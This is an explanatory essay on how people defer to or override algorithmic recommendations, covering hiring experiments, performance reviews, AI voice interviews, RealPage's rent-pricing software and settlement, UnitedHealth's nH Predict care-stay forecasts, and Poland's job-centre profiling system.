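The economist Jason Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws nearly the opposite lesson from these numbers. On his reading, recruiters were right about equally often without AI (72.3%), with the weaker AI (75.4%) and with the better AI (74.4%). But the better AI was right 85% of the time on its own, so an employer who followed it would have beaten the recruiters in all three groups by about ten points. The recruiters with the weaker AI added nothing to its accuracy, and those with the better AI made its results much worse. Collins therefore thinks that, in simple prediction tasks like this one, we should "remove them" rather than try to keep people attentive. He adds that research on statistical prediction commonly finds that a good algorithm improves a person's decisions, but that the two together still do worse than the algorithm alone.

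The recruiters with the almost perfect AI support his case. Dell'Acqua had told them the AI was right more than 99% of the time, and they had seen it perform during practice. They still rejected about 15% of its recommendations, which lowered their accuracy to roughly that of the 85% AI on its own.

Recruiters using the 85% accurate AI rejected about 26 of every 100 recommendations. Their final accuracy was 74.4%, so they must have corrected about 8 of the AI's 15 errors and replaced about 18 of its 85 correct answers with wrong ones. They had some ability to spot the AI's mistakes, but they overrode it far too often.

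The same calculation gives an odd result for the weaker AI. Recruiters rejected about 47 of its recommendations in every 100 and finished at 75.4%, which implies that they corrected almost 24 of its 25 errors while wrongly overruling 23 correct answers. People who got 72% right unaided seem unlikely to have caught nearly every error. Either the paper's measure of following the AI captures something other than agreement with its yes or no, or some of the averages are wrong. This is one more reason not to rely heavily on the comparison between the two AIs.

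Collins also doubts that the accuracy result would replicate, because the difference between the two treatments was small and the p-value only just reached 0.05. He is more optimistic about the results for time and effort, but he points out that the two groups read different descriptions as well as different percentages. The better AI was described as performing "very well" and making "a few" mistakes, and the weaker one as performing "well" and making "some". He suspects that people hardly react to the difference between 75% and 85%, and that the wording may have caused the effect. If so, an employer could keep the better AI and describe it more modestly, which would be much cheaper than using a worse one.

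### Should employers remove the recruiter?

Collins is right about the task that Dell'Acqua set. The recruiters had to predict a single test score from a few facts about each applicant. Those facts came from the same survey that engineers had used to build the algorithms, so the recruiters had no private information, and Meehl would have expected them to predict less accurately than the algorithms.

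Few employers care only about mathematical ability, though. Dell'Acqua's instructions said that the company would consider other skills separately. Imagine that software recommends 100 applicants who can all do the maths, but 40 of them would make poor engineers because they can't work with other people. A recruiter rejects 20 of those 40, along with 10 applicants who would have made good engineers. Of the 70 people left, 50 would be good engineers, which raises the share from 60% to 71%. An experiment that scored only mathematical ability would count all 30 rejections as mistakes.

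So an AI that is 85% accurate about one trait may be much less accurate about who will do the job well. But this argument only helps the recruiter if she can judge the other traits, and the evidence for that is mixed. The managers in Hoffman's study could weigh anything they had learned from an interview, yet those who overruled the test more made worse hires. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026), a field experiment on automated interviews, found several cognitive biases in human recruiters' assessments that were absent from the AI's. But Hoffman and colleagues cite research by Li and Agha in which expert reviewers of scientific grant proposals provided useful information that CVs and other numerical measures had missed.

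The case for removing people is therefore strongest for simple jobs with easily measured results, and much weaker for complicated ones. An employer who removes them also has to consider how applicants will respond. Dell'Acqua mentions websites that check a CV against screening software before the applicant sends it, to help it get past the filter. A recruiter might notice a CV written for a machine, but Dell'Acqua's experiment included no such CVs, so we don't know how often that would happen.

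### Recommendations that favour one race

Employers may also keep a person in charge because they fear that software will discriminate, but this only works if the person notices the discrimination. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, a 2025 study led from the University of Washington, Wilson, Sim and colleagues tested this with 528 people recruited online.

For each job, participants read five CVs and had four minutes to choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white, two belonged to one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic), and one was plainly unqualified. The researchers had checked beforehand that people considered the other four about equally qualified. A participant who avoided the unqualified candidate therefore had to choose either two white candidates and one from the other group, or the reverse.

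Without AI, participants chose mostly white candidates 49% of the time for high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner or construction manager. This figure rose to 90% when a simulated AI recommended only the white candidates, and fell to 9% when it recommended only the non-white candidates. Participants also copied milder biases that the researchers had based on the behaviour of real language models. When the AI favoured white candidates for high-status jobs about 74% of the time, participants favoured them 75% of the time.

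Even participants who rated the AI's recommendations as poor were about 45 percentage points less likely to choose a white majority for high-status jobs when it recommended only non-white candidates. Hiring experience made no detectable difference. Before looking at any CVs, some participants took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status. This seemed to make them about 13% more likely to choose candidates who went against the usual stereotype, but none of the individual comparisons behind that figure was statistically significant.

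The experiment may exaggerate how easily a professional would go along with a biased AI. Participants chose among imaginary candidates and did not have to answer for the result. The four main candidates were also equally good, so following the AI never meant picking a worse one, and using advice to break a tie is reasonable. But each participant could see the pattern in the AI's recommendations on a single screen. In the most extreme conditions, it recommended both candidates of one race and neither of the other.

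These results do not fully support Collins's advice to remove the person. Participants were a poor safeguard because they reduced the most extreme biases only slightly, but leaving the decision to the AI would have been slightly worse. Removing the AI would have worked best, since people without it treated the groups about equally. The researchers' Brookings commentary, *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, concludes that rules requiring a person to take part in such decisions do not solve the problem. Employers would learn more by checking the software's recommendations for bias across thousands of applicants than by asking each recruiter to notice it among five.

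### Ratings that managers would rather not give

Once someone has the job, their manager may receive a computed score for their performance, and the manager has to live with the consequences of using it. UNSW Business School's *What's behind the hidden manager bias risk in AI performance reviews?* describes an experiment by Lin, Cheng and Humphreys with 242 experienced managers. Each evaluated an imaginary employee with the help of an algorithm that scored customer relationships. About 60% of managers used the algorithm's recommendation when it was a high rating, compared with about 42% when it was a low one.

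Managers' reluctance to use low ratings was associated with a fear of damaging their relationship with the employee, and they did not seem to think the algorithm was technically flawed. Neither automation bias nor a general algorithm aversion explains this very well, because managers accepted the same algorithm when they liked its answer. Their reluctance is closer to the kb term in Hoffman's formula, where a manager gives weight to something other than the employee's value to the firm. An average adherence rate of about 50% would hide this difference between welcome and unwelcome ratings.

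Managers who could adjust the final rating were no more likely to use the algorithm when it gave a low one, although being able to make small changes had made people more willing to use an algorithm in Dietvorst's research. But when managers could change how much weight the algorithm gave to different kinds of customer feedback, 63% used it, which removed the gap in use between low and high ratings. UNSW Business School attributes this to managers feeling that they understood how the algorithm reached its result.

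This finding is useful to an employer who wants managers to use the software, but using it more may not make their ratings more accurate. The employee was imaginary, so there was no true performance to compare the ratings with. In a real office, managers who can change the weights might also adjust them until a poor rating becomes one they are comfortable giving. An employer could check for this by recording the rating before and after each adjustment.

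### When the AI interviews and a person decides

In the experiments described so far, software made a recommendation from information it already had. Software can also collect the information and leave the decision to a person. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested this with PSG Global Solutions, which recruits staff for other firms, on applicants for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. Some applicants spoke to a human recruiter, some spoke to an AI voice agent that told them at the start it was an AI, and others could choose between the two. A human recruiter then reviewed each interview and the applicant's scores on a language and reasoning test, and decided whether to make an offer.

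*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI in recruitment, reports that 67,056 of the 70,884 applications were eligible and entered the trial. The main results compare the 53,660 applications that the researchers assigned directly to an AI or a human interviewer.

Of the applicants whom the AI interviewed, 9.73% received an offer, compared with 8.70% of those whom a person interviewed, an increase of 12%. The company's recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse. Applicants interviewed by the AI were also 18% more likely to start a job and 17% more likely to stay for at least a month. Among people who accepted an offer, those interviewed by the AI were about 6% more likely to still be there after a month, whereas we might expect them to leave sooner if recruiters had merely become more lenient. Jabarian and Henkel's 2026 revision of *Voice AI in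 Firms* adds that the workers hired after AI interviews were no less productive.

The researchers attribute this to the AI interviewing people more consistently while still responding to what each of them said. Its interviews covered slightly more topics on average, and 42% met the researchers' standard for a comprehensive interview, compared with 39% of those by human recruiters. However, about 5% of applicants ended the interview because they did not want to talk to an AI, and technical problems occurred in 7% of cases. Most applicants were still happy with the AI, and 78% of those who had a choice picked it.

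Part of the improvement may have come from recruiters being fairer, or more generous, towards applicants they did not interview themselves. Recruiters who conducted an interview also judged it, whereas those who judged an AI interview had taken no part in it. To separate this effect from the AI's, the trial would have needed a group in which one recruiter interviewed and another decided. The trial also followed workers in simple jobs for a short time. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the company after the study ended, although the company had no role in the analysis.

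The trial is good evidence that an AI can collect useful information for a human decision, but it doesn't show whether the human decision was useful, because no applicants were chosen by a formula alone. Jabarian and Henkel found that recruiters gave less weight to the interview and more to the language test when the AI had done the interviewing, so they were already relying more on the information a formula could handle most easily. The company could test whether the recruiters' decisions help by letting a formula choose among a random share of applicants, where the law allows it, and comparing how long those hires and the recruiters' hires stay.

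When a recruiter interviewed applicants herself, her private information came mainly from impressions that never reached the file. Under this arrangement, everything she knows about an applicant comes from a recording and a test score that the company also holds. The company can check her decisions more easily, and it has less reason to think that her overrides reflect information the software lacks. If the company later wanted to stop using the AI, it would need recruiters who could still interview well, and those who had only reviewed recordings for several years might be out of practice.

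## Apartment rents: competing landlords with the same pricing software

An employer who follows a poor hiring score ends up with a bad hire, but a landlord who follows pricing software may be able to pass the cost on to tenants. In August 2024 the US government sued RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords across the country. The government alleged that competing landlords gave RealPage confidential data, received recommendations based on each other's data, and charged higher rents as a result. If so, the landlords profited from following the software at their tenants' expense.

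No court has ruled on whether this is true, because RealPage and the government settled without a trial. Most of the public detail about how landlords' staff used the software comes from the Department of Justice's *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025), which contains the amended complaint of January 2025. The complaint quotes RealPage's internal documents and testimony from landlords' staff, but the government chose the quotations to support its case.

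### How the software arrives at a rent

The allegations mainly concern two of RealPage's products, YieldStar and its successor AI Revenue Management (AIRM), which worked in much the same way. A third, Lease Rent Options (LRO), relied mostly on competitor information that landlords entered themselves. They took it from public websites or, the government alleges, sometimes got it by asking the competitors.

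Landlords who used YieldStar or AIRM agreed to share data on every lease, and RealPage updated the data each night. The data included the rent after discounts, the length of the lease and the number of people who had visited or applied. Anyone can look up an advertised rent, but competitors can't normally see the rent a new tenant agreed to pay or the rent on a renewed lease. The two products covered about 3 million homes. The Department of Justice alleges that RealPage also used confidential records of more than 16 million homes from its other products, including many whose landlords did not use its pricing software.

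Each night the software recommended a rent for every "floor plan", a group of similar apartments in one building. It forecast how many of them would become vacant and how many people would apply, and recommended a change if the building was not signing leases at the expected pace. It also compared the building with similar ones nearby, using their private lease data. If their rents had risen, it recommended an increase even when the building's own supply and demand were in balance. To choose the size of a change, it estimated how many leases the building would gain or lose at each possible rent, partly from competitors' data.

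According to the complaint, the method favoured higher rents. The software could recommend a rent above the range that comparable buildings charged, but never one below it. It also raised the rent on any lease due to end when many other apartments would become available, but made no matching reduction for leases ending at quieter times. If the landlord used a setting that RealPage strongly recommended, this calculation included competitors' apartments. The software made this adjustment after the manager had accepted or rejected the floor-plan rent, so a landlord who overrode every recommendation could still charge rents that reflected competitors' private data.

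RealPage says that a building's own supply and demand are "much more important than a competitor's rents", and that it uses anonymised data from many sources to estimate how demand responds to price (quoted in Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026, *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*). Both sides therefore accept that outside rent data went into the calculation, but they disagree about how it affected rents.

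### What a manager had to do to refuse

The landlord's property manager had to review the recommendations by 9.30 every morning. For each floor plan she could accept the new rent, keep yesterday's or enter her own. She could accept all the recommendations together but had to reject them one at a time, with a written reason for each. RealPage told managers that the reason had to be something the model could not take into account, such as building work nearby, and not just a preference for another price.

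The rule seems sensible because managers had to give private information, which many of the overrides in the car-parts and hiring studies seem to have lacked. But the manager knew that a pricing adviser, usually a RealPage employee, would read her explanation. If the adviser disagreed, for example because she proposed a cut when the software recommended an increase, the adviser would stop the process and send the dispute to the landlord's regional manager, who was typically the manager's boss. A manager who wanted to keep yesterday's rent on six floor plans had to write six explanations and perhaps defend them to her boss, while accepting the recommendations took almost no effort.

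Landlords could also let the software approve its own recommendations. By default, automatic acceptance allowed changes of up to 3% a day and 8% a week, so a rent of $2,000 could rise by $160 in a week without anyone approving it. Landlords could change these limits or switch the feature off. The Department of Justice alleges that RealPage trained its advisers to persuade reluctant clients to switch it on with a limit of 0%, so that it accepted no changes. The adviser then only had to persuade the client to raise the limit. Internal training material described the long-term aim as getting clients to trust the software enough to accept, in effect, all its recommendations.

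The pressure extended to how landlords ran their business. Clients of the advisory service agreed to judge the software by revenue growth rather than occupancy, and to adjust their leasing agents' commissions to match. Landlords who preferred their own advisers had to send them on a RealPage course with a written exam. In at least 683 zip codes, a single RealPage adviser was responsible for buildings managed by different landlords, so competitors could share a human adviser as well as the software.

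Arrangements like these can make landlords dependent on the software they defer to, because a landlord that leaves must also change its targets, pay and training. Calder-Wang and Kim report that about 96.5% of RealPage's users renewed in 2019, and they suggest that such changes are hard to reverse. Satisfied customers also renew, though, so we can't tell from this figure how many felt unable to leave.

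### How often landlords accepted

RealPage counts a recommendation as accepted if the final rent is within 1% of it. By that definition, the Department of Justice puts the average acceptance rate for new leases between January 2017 and June 2023 at 40–50%. RealPage can point to this as evidence that landlords decided rents for themselves, and it has said they may follow, modify or ignore its recommendations. The government replies that the definition is too narrow, because nearly 60% of final rents were within 2.5% of the recommendation and more than 85% were within 5%. Calder-Wang and Kim cite a press report that managers accepted 80–90% of recommended rents.

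None of these figures measures influence very well. If the software recommends $2,000, every rent from $1,900 to $2,100 is within 5%, so a manager who never saw the recommendation and kept yesterday's rent would often be in that range. But a manager who rejects a 4% increase and settles for 2% may have been strongly influenced by the software, even though the log records a rejection. To measure influence, we would need to know what the manager would have charged without the recommendation.

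### When following the advice is profitable

Suppose two landlords own similar buildings, each with 100 tenants paying $2,000 a month and a few empty apartments. If one landlord raises the rent to $2,100, eight tenants leave, and five of them move to the other building. If both landlords raise the rent to $2,100, those five have no reason to move, so each landlord loses only three tenants. The table shows one building's number of tenants and monthly revenue, depending on what both landlords charge.

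| | Other building charges $2,000 | Other building charges $2,100 |
|---|---|---|
| This building charges $2,000 | 100 tenants, $200,000 | 105 tenants, $210,000 |
| This building charges $2,100 | 92 tenants, $193,200 | 97 tenants, $203,700 |

A landlord who raises the rent alone loses money, but if both managers follow a recommendation to charge $2,100, each building earns $3,700 more than if both had stayed at $2,000. The remaining tenants pay $100 more a month, and six others have to find somewhere else to live.

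Neither manager has made a mistake in the ordinary sense, since each followed a recommendation and her building's revenue went up. Their deference harms the tenants because the advice served the landlords well, so this is not a shared error. An experiment like Zalando's would not reveal the harm, because it would measure the seller's profit.

Pressure to accept the software's recommendations matters more here than in a shop. In the example, either manager could earn another $6,300 by overriding the software and going back to $2,000 while the other building charges $2,100. Landlords therefore gain from the higher rent only if few of them undercut it, and anything that discourages overrides helps to keep it in place. But RealPage might have discouraged overrides to protect clients from their managers' misjudgements, even if its software had only been finding the best rent for each building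 separately. The pressure is consistent with both explanations, so we have to look at what happened to rents.

### Better pricing or coordination?

Calder-Wang and Kim, economists at the Wharton School and Boston College, compared buildings that used pricing software with buildings that did not. They used old industry surveys, press releases and social media to identify which management companies had adopted the software, and when. Their data included annual rents and occupancy from 2005 to 2019 in 50 metropolitan areas, covering 37,216 buildings by 2019. About 34% of the apartments in the data were priced with the software by that year.

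Even without coordination, software could raise rents by detecting growth in demand sooner than a landlord would. Calder-Wang and Kim call this responsive pricing. They use "coordination" to mean that landlords set rents as if they were maximising their joint profit, whether or not they had agreed to. The two explanations lead to different predictions, shown in the table.

| | Responsive pricing | Coordination |
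|---|---|---|
| Users compared with non-users in a recession | Lower rents, fuller buildings | Higher rents, emptier buildings |
| Users compared with non-users in a boom | Higher rents, emptier buildings | Higher rents, emptier buildings |
| Users with more fellow users nearby | Rents and occupancy move in the same direction | Rents rise, occupancy falls |

During the recession of 2008 to 2010, buildings with the software charged less than similar buildings without it and were fuller, which is clear evidence of responsive pricing. A tenant looking for an apartment in 2009 may therefore have been better off with a landlord who followed the software's recommendations. During the recovery of 2014 to 2016, buildings with the software charged more than similar buildings without it and had more vacancies.

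There were also signs of coordination. Where more buildings in a neighbourhood used the same software, its users charged higher rents and had lower occupancy. Responsive pricing alone doesn't predict this combination, and neither does unusually strong local demand, which should have filled the buildings. The share of nearby buildings using the other company's software had no statistically significant effect. Higher costs in those neighbourhoods could still have produced the same pattern.

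To deal with costs, the economists built a model of how renters choose a home, using ten cities. In the model, a typical building that raises its rent by 1% loses about 3.3% of its demand, but if all the buildings in the data raise their rents by 1% together, they lose only about 1.3%. A landlord who takes the other buildings' profits into account will therefore charge more. The researchers write the landlord's aim as

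own profit + τ × (profits of other landlords with the same software).

Landlords compete if τ is 0 and act like a single company if it is 1. Each value implies a different markup over cost, and subtracting that markup from the actual rent gives an estimate of the landlord's costs. The better model is the one whose estimated costs are less related to factors that should affect only markups.

Until RealPage bought LRO in 2017, the two products belonged to rival companies. For that period, the test favoured full coordination (τ = 1) over competition (τ = 0) among users of each product, but it found no significant evidence of coordination between the two groups. The researchers estimated the average difference in markup between full coordination and competition at $25 per apartment per month in 2019.

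### How firm is the $25?

The size of the effect is quite uncertain. Slides by Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) for the same research give $53 a month, more than twice the paper's $25, and state that the study is not forensic evidence of collusion. The paper applies its $25 to 4.2 million apartments and arrives at about $1.5 billion a year, although $25 × 12 × 4.2 million is closer to $1.3 billion. An earlier White House study, the Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024), estimated $70 a month and more than $3.8 billion in 2023, according to a summary by the housing coalition NLIHC, *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs*. Both studies estimate only the cost of coordination, not the software's total effect on rents, which would include the lower rents in a recession.

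The landlords may also not have coordinated at all. The test shows which of two models fits better, and both could be wrong. In a preliminary draft, *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) point out that pooling information can change prices even when every landlord is still competing. Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol, whose work is discussed in a PYMNTS article, argue that nearly full buildings gain little from coordination because their rivals have few empty apartments to offer a tenant who leaves. That could explain why the $25 is fairly small. They also note that a landlord may keep an apartment empty in the hope of a better rent later. If the software made landlords more patient, it might raise both rents and vacancies without any coordination, but that alone would not explain why the pattern followed the number of nearby landlords using the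 same software.

RealPage's purchase of LRO allowed another test for coordination, because it put nearly all users of pricing software under one company. If the software helped landlords coordinate, rents should have risen most where the two products had previously split the market. Calder-Wang and Kim found no significant effect on rents or occupancy in the following year. This result doesn't settle much, because it is consistent both with no coordination and with RealPage's statement that it kept the two systems separate.

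The test also found coordination among LRO's users before the purchase, which is more puzzling because LRO depended mainly on what landlords typed in about their competitors. Software may be able to push rents towards the joint optimum without a shared pool of private data, or the test may be picking up something else that users had in common. The study ends in 2019, so it doesn't cover AIRM, which RealPage launched in 2020.

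There is strong evidence that the software helped landlords respond to demand, but only suggestive evidence that it also led them to set prices as a group. No single dollar figure deserves much weight.

### What RealPage agreed to change

The government and RealPage proposed a settlement on 24 November 2025. The Real Deal's *RealPage settles DOJ antitrust suit* (2025) reported that RealPage would pay no financial penalty and admit no wrongdoing. National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit* quoted RealPage's chief executive, Dirk Wakeham, as saying that the software helps landlords make "informed, independent decisions". The table compares the practices alleged in the complaint with the terms of the Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025).

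| Alleged practice | Proposed term |
|---|---|
| Competitors' private data helped to set daily rents | RealPage may not use other owners' private data for this, with a narrow exception for buildings that lack their own history |
| RealPage trained its models on recent private leases | Other owners' data must be at least 12 months old and not come from current leases |
| Recommendations could go above the market range but not below it | Landlords must be able to let them go as far below the range as above it |
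| Automatic acceptance came with preset limits | Each user must set the limits |
| Managers had to justify rejections to an adviser | RealPage may not prohibit, discourage or impede overrides |

The data rules are stricter than they appear in the table. RealPage may train only one model on other owners' old rents, the one that predicts whether a tenant will renew after receiving an offer. Its models must not identify local effects for areas smaller than a state. The exception for buildings without their own history lasts until they have two years of data, and the borrowed data must come from a different metropolitan area. RealPage must also stop using market surveys to collect private data for pricing.

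Any limit on how far a recommended rent can move from the previous day's must be the same for increases and decreases. RealPage must not require landlords to accept a recommended rent, reward them for accepting it, or reward its own staff for getting them to accept it. A court-appointed monitor with access to the code will check compliance for three years, and the government may extend this period by up to 18 months.

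*Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns* (Perlman, 2026) reported on 1 May that the government had defended its settlement with RealPage against criticism from a group that favours tougher enforcement. *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (Dixon, 2026) reported on 19 May that a federal judge had approved the settlement. A July filing by the Department of Justice (2026) in its case against another landlord refers to the judgment as entered. WSOC-TV reported after the approval that North Carolina was still pursuing its own case.

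Landlords have also faced legal action for following the software. Greystar, which manages more than 820,000 apartments, reached its own settlement with the federal government and agreed to pay nine states $7 million, Courthouse News reported. A landlord in this position can't count on the defence that it only followed a software company's advice.

Some states and cities have gone further than the federal settlement. San Francisco and Philadelphia banned such software in 2024. In October 2025, New York prohibited landlords from setting rents with software that gathers data from several owners and recommends prices. RealPage sued to block the law the following month.

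The settlement still allows landlords to defer to the software. They can have it accept recommendations automatically within limits as wide as they like, and they can record their managers' reasons for rejecting a recommendation. RealPage's advisers can still discuss rents with competing landlords one at a time, using only public data and that landlord's own. If private data caused the coordination, the new recommendations should be less harmful even when every manager accepts them. But if the result for LRO is right, rents could stay too high without the private data, and a property manager whose employer judges her by revenue would have little reason to object.

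## Care claims and job centres: staff who approve a computed result

A property manager who rejects the rent RealPage recommends may have to defend her decision to her boss. Employees of health insurers and job centres have reported similar pressure when deciding who gets medical care or help finding work. Their employers usually describe the computed result as advice and say that a person makes the decision. Whether that is true depends on what happens to an employee who disagrees with the software.

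### What nH Predict predicts

Most Americans eligible for Medicare, the federal health insurance for older people, are now in Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run. The government pays the insurer a set amount per member, so the insurer gains by spending less on care. One large expense is a stay in a skilled nursing facility, where patients recover after leaving hospital. In traditional Medicare, such a stay cost about $14,650 on average in 2022, compared with about $1,907 for 30 days of care at home, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024).

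naviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020, manages these stays for UnitedHealth's own insurer, UnitedHealthcare, and for other companies. Its software, nH Predict, compares a new patient with similar earlier ones. It forecasts how much function the patient will regain, how much therapy they will need and how long they will stay. It also estimates the risk of a return to hospital, where similar patients went next and how much help the patient will need there. This description comes from UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), a court filing in a lawsuit over the software.

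The dispute is mainly about the predicted length of stay. The insurer has to decide whether a particular patient still needs daily skilled care, and even an excellent forecast of how long similar patients usually stay can't settle that. If similar patients stayed for 17 days on average, many of them stayed longer, and an insurer that stopped paying for everyone on day 17 would cut off some people who still needed care.

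About 1,500 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, follow patients who are already in a facility. A coordinator can approve more days herself. If she can't establish that the patient still qualifies, she refers the case to one of about 122 medical directors, who are doctors and the only staff who can end the cover. In principle this favours the patient, because only a refusal requires a second employee.

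However, coordinators also use nH Predict to help set each review date. It can therefore influence when somebody asks whether the patient should leave, even if the doctor who answers never looks at the forecast. UnitedHealth Group says that coordinators set these dates using their own clinical judgement, and that regular reviews are consistent with Medicare's rules.

### Did staff have to match the prediction?

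According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's Denied by AI series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024), Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT reported in 2023 that naviHealth told case managers to keep stays within 3% of the predicted number of days, and later within 1%. The AI Incident Database dates the two targets to 2022 and 2023 and attributes them to documents that STAT obtained. STAT's summary, in the Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*, describes the 1% as an overall target and says employees who did not keep close to the predictions could lose their jobs.

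One per cent of a 17-day stay is about four hours. Nobody could get that close for every patient, so the target makes sense only as a total. Suppose a coordinator has 20 patients with predicted stays of 17 days each, or 340 days in all. She can extend any single stay, but a margin of 1% allows her only 3.4 extra days for the whole group. If one patient gets an infection and needs ten more days, she will miss the target unless the others leave a combined total of almost seven days early.

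A target like this can also make the software look better than it is. If coordinators match stays to the predictions, the predictions will turn out accurate, whether or not the patients were ready to leave.

STAT also reported that when employees argued for more time, the company's doctors deferred to the algorithm. Ross and Herman obtained the records of a patient named Walter, whose predicted stay was 16.6 days. A naviHealth medical director cited that figure while asserting that she was now too well to qualify, and two days later she received a payment denial. Senate investigators describe what appears to be the same case, in which the patient's lawyer said the denial came on day 17. This is good evidence that the forecast was part of a doctor's reasoning. But UnitedHealth was not Walter's insurer, and it had not yet bought naviHealth when the stay in the Senate report began in June 2019.

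Neither the Senate inquiry nor the court has confirmed the targets. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations obtained more than 280,000 pages from three large insurers, but its report relies on STAT for the claim that staff had to follow the algorithm. The subcommittee says that informal pressure on employees is unlikely to appear in official records. That may be true in general, but STAT says it saw this target in company documents, so a court should be able to obtain those documents.

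The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued in March, requires UnitedHealth to hand over records going back to November 2017 of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined coordinators and medical directors. UnitedHealth had objected that the request was too broad and intruded on employees' privacy. The order makes no finding about what the records contain. For now, the evidence for the targets is detailed reporting based on internal documents and employees' accounts. This evidence makes it likely that the targets existed, but the court has not yet tested it.

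UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict determines anyone's cover and says that medical directors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on the software. A spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth division that bought naviHealth, told Becker's that the tool is a guide to inform families and care providers about what help a patient may need (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*). UnitedHealth's account could be true even if coordinators had targets. A coordinator who was over her target could refer more patients to the doctors, and even if each doctor judged the case honestly, the software would still have affected which patients risked losing their cover.

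Patients and their families sued in November 2023. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of their claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He allowed the contract claims to continue. Those claims depend on whether UnitedHealthcare kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Magistrate Judge Elkins (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of all affected members, and expects the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

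In August 2026 UnitedHealth asked to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which broadly prevents courts from revisiting prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The patients argued in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026) that the request came far too late. The court had still not considered whether nH Predict replaced doctors.

### Why successful appeals don't give an error rate

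The lawsuit claims that more than 90% of appealed denials based on nH Predict are reversed, according to the AI Incident Database. Patients who appealed may not be typical of everyone who was refused, so this figure does not show that nine in ten of all denials are wrong.

Let a be the share of denials that patients appeal, w the share of those that are wrong, and u the share of the other denials that are wrong. The error rate for all denials is

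a × w + (1 − a) × u.

In 2022, patients appealed fewer than 10% of denied requests for care across all Medicare Advantage plans. Suppose they appeal 100 of 1,000 denials and win 90. The error rate across all 1,000 could be anywhere from 9%, if the other 900 denials were all correct, to 99%, if they were all wrong. We can't narrow this range using the appeals alone, because they provide no information about the denials that weren't appealed. Patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, which would make the overall error rate lower than 90%. But some people with strong cases will be too ill or confused to appeal.

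A reversal also doesn't prove that the first reviewer made a mistake with the information available, because the hospital may have sent better records with the appeal. Nor does a wrong denial prove that the software's forecast was wrong, since the forecast and the patient's entitlement are different things.

A better way to estimate the error rate is to review a sample of all denials, including those that nobody appealed. The health department's inspector general did this for requests that Medicare Advantage insurers denied in 2019, and found that 13% of them met Medicare's rules. At that rate, insurers would have wrongly refused almost 85,000 requests in a year. The sample covered all types of care, so it doesn't give the rate for nursing stays that ended early. However, the inspectors identified care after a hospital stay as among the areas where wrongful denials were most likely.

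In July 2026, two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) wrote to UnitedHealthcare about new findings from the inspector general. The company had reversed 99.7% of appealed denials for admission to skilled nursing facilities. This figure is even more striking than the one in the lawsuit, and it reflects very badly on the people and procedures behind the denials. But it is weak evidence about nH Predict, because these patients were asking to enter a facility, not to stay longer, and UnitedHealth says its coordinators stopped using the software for admission reviews in May 2023.

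UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for these admissions rose from 1.4% in 2019 to 12.6% in 2022, the first full year in which naviHealth managed them. The timing makes it reasonable to suspect naviHealth, but its arrival changed the staff and procedures as well as the software, so the rise can't show how much each contributed.

In December 2022 a group at UnitedHealthcare discussed using machine learning to identify cases likely to lead to an appeal. An internal email described the aim as making the right decision earlier. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations suspects that the company was more interested in denials that patients would challenge than in wrongful denials generally. The documents don't settle this, but if an insurer corrected only the mistakes that patients were likely to contest, fewer appeals would succeed and patients who would never appeal would be no better off.

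### Poland: clerks who changed fewer than one result in a hundred

Polish job centres introduced a scoring system in 2014 that sorted unemployed people into three groups, called profiles. According to GISWatch, an annual review of technology and human rights, a clerk interviewed each person using a computer, and the system gave each piece of information between 0 and 8 points. The total determined the person's profile, which determined what kinds of help they could apply for.

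In the interview, the clerk asked about the main obstacle to returning to work but had to choose the answer from a set list of 22, according to an article published by HIIG, a German internet research institute. The article reports that 2% of unemployed people were in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third. People in the third were considered the hardest to employ and could get very little help.

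The system was supposed to be advisory, and clerks could change a person's profile. But the labour ministry also wanted job centres to make decisions more uniformly, which is hard if clerks often use their discretion. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports early statistics suggesting that clerks overrode the result in just under one case in 100. Most lacked the time to consider the result in detail. They also feared trouble from their supervisors if somebody later questioned their decision.

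The adherence rate above 99% is not reassuring, because the scoring system was flawed. In *Are the algorithms misleading?*, Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021) found that it failed basic methodological standards. The data about unemployed people were unreliable, and the designers had misapplied a statistical model from psychology. They had also fitted the formula to their assumptions rather than to the results of their analysis.

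Even if every override corrected a mistake, the clerks' changes to 1% of results would raise the share of people in the right profile by only one percentage point. An employer who relies on staff to catch a system's errors therefore needs to know roughly how often the system is wrong before deciding whether an override rate is too low.

The figure may understate the clerks' influence, because they chose which of the 22 answers to record. A clerk who thought someone needed more help might have been able to select an answer that led to a better profile without an override appearing in the log. This would have been an odd kind of human control, since the clerk would be correcting the system by giving it different facts.

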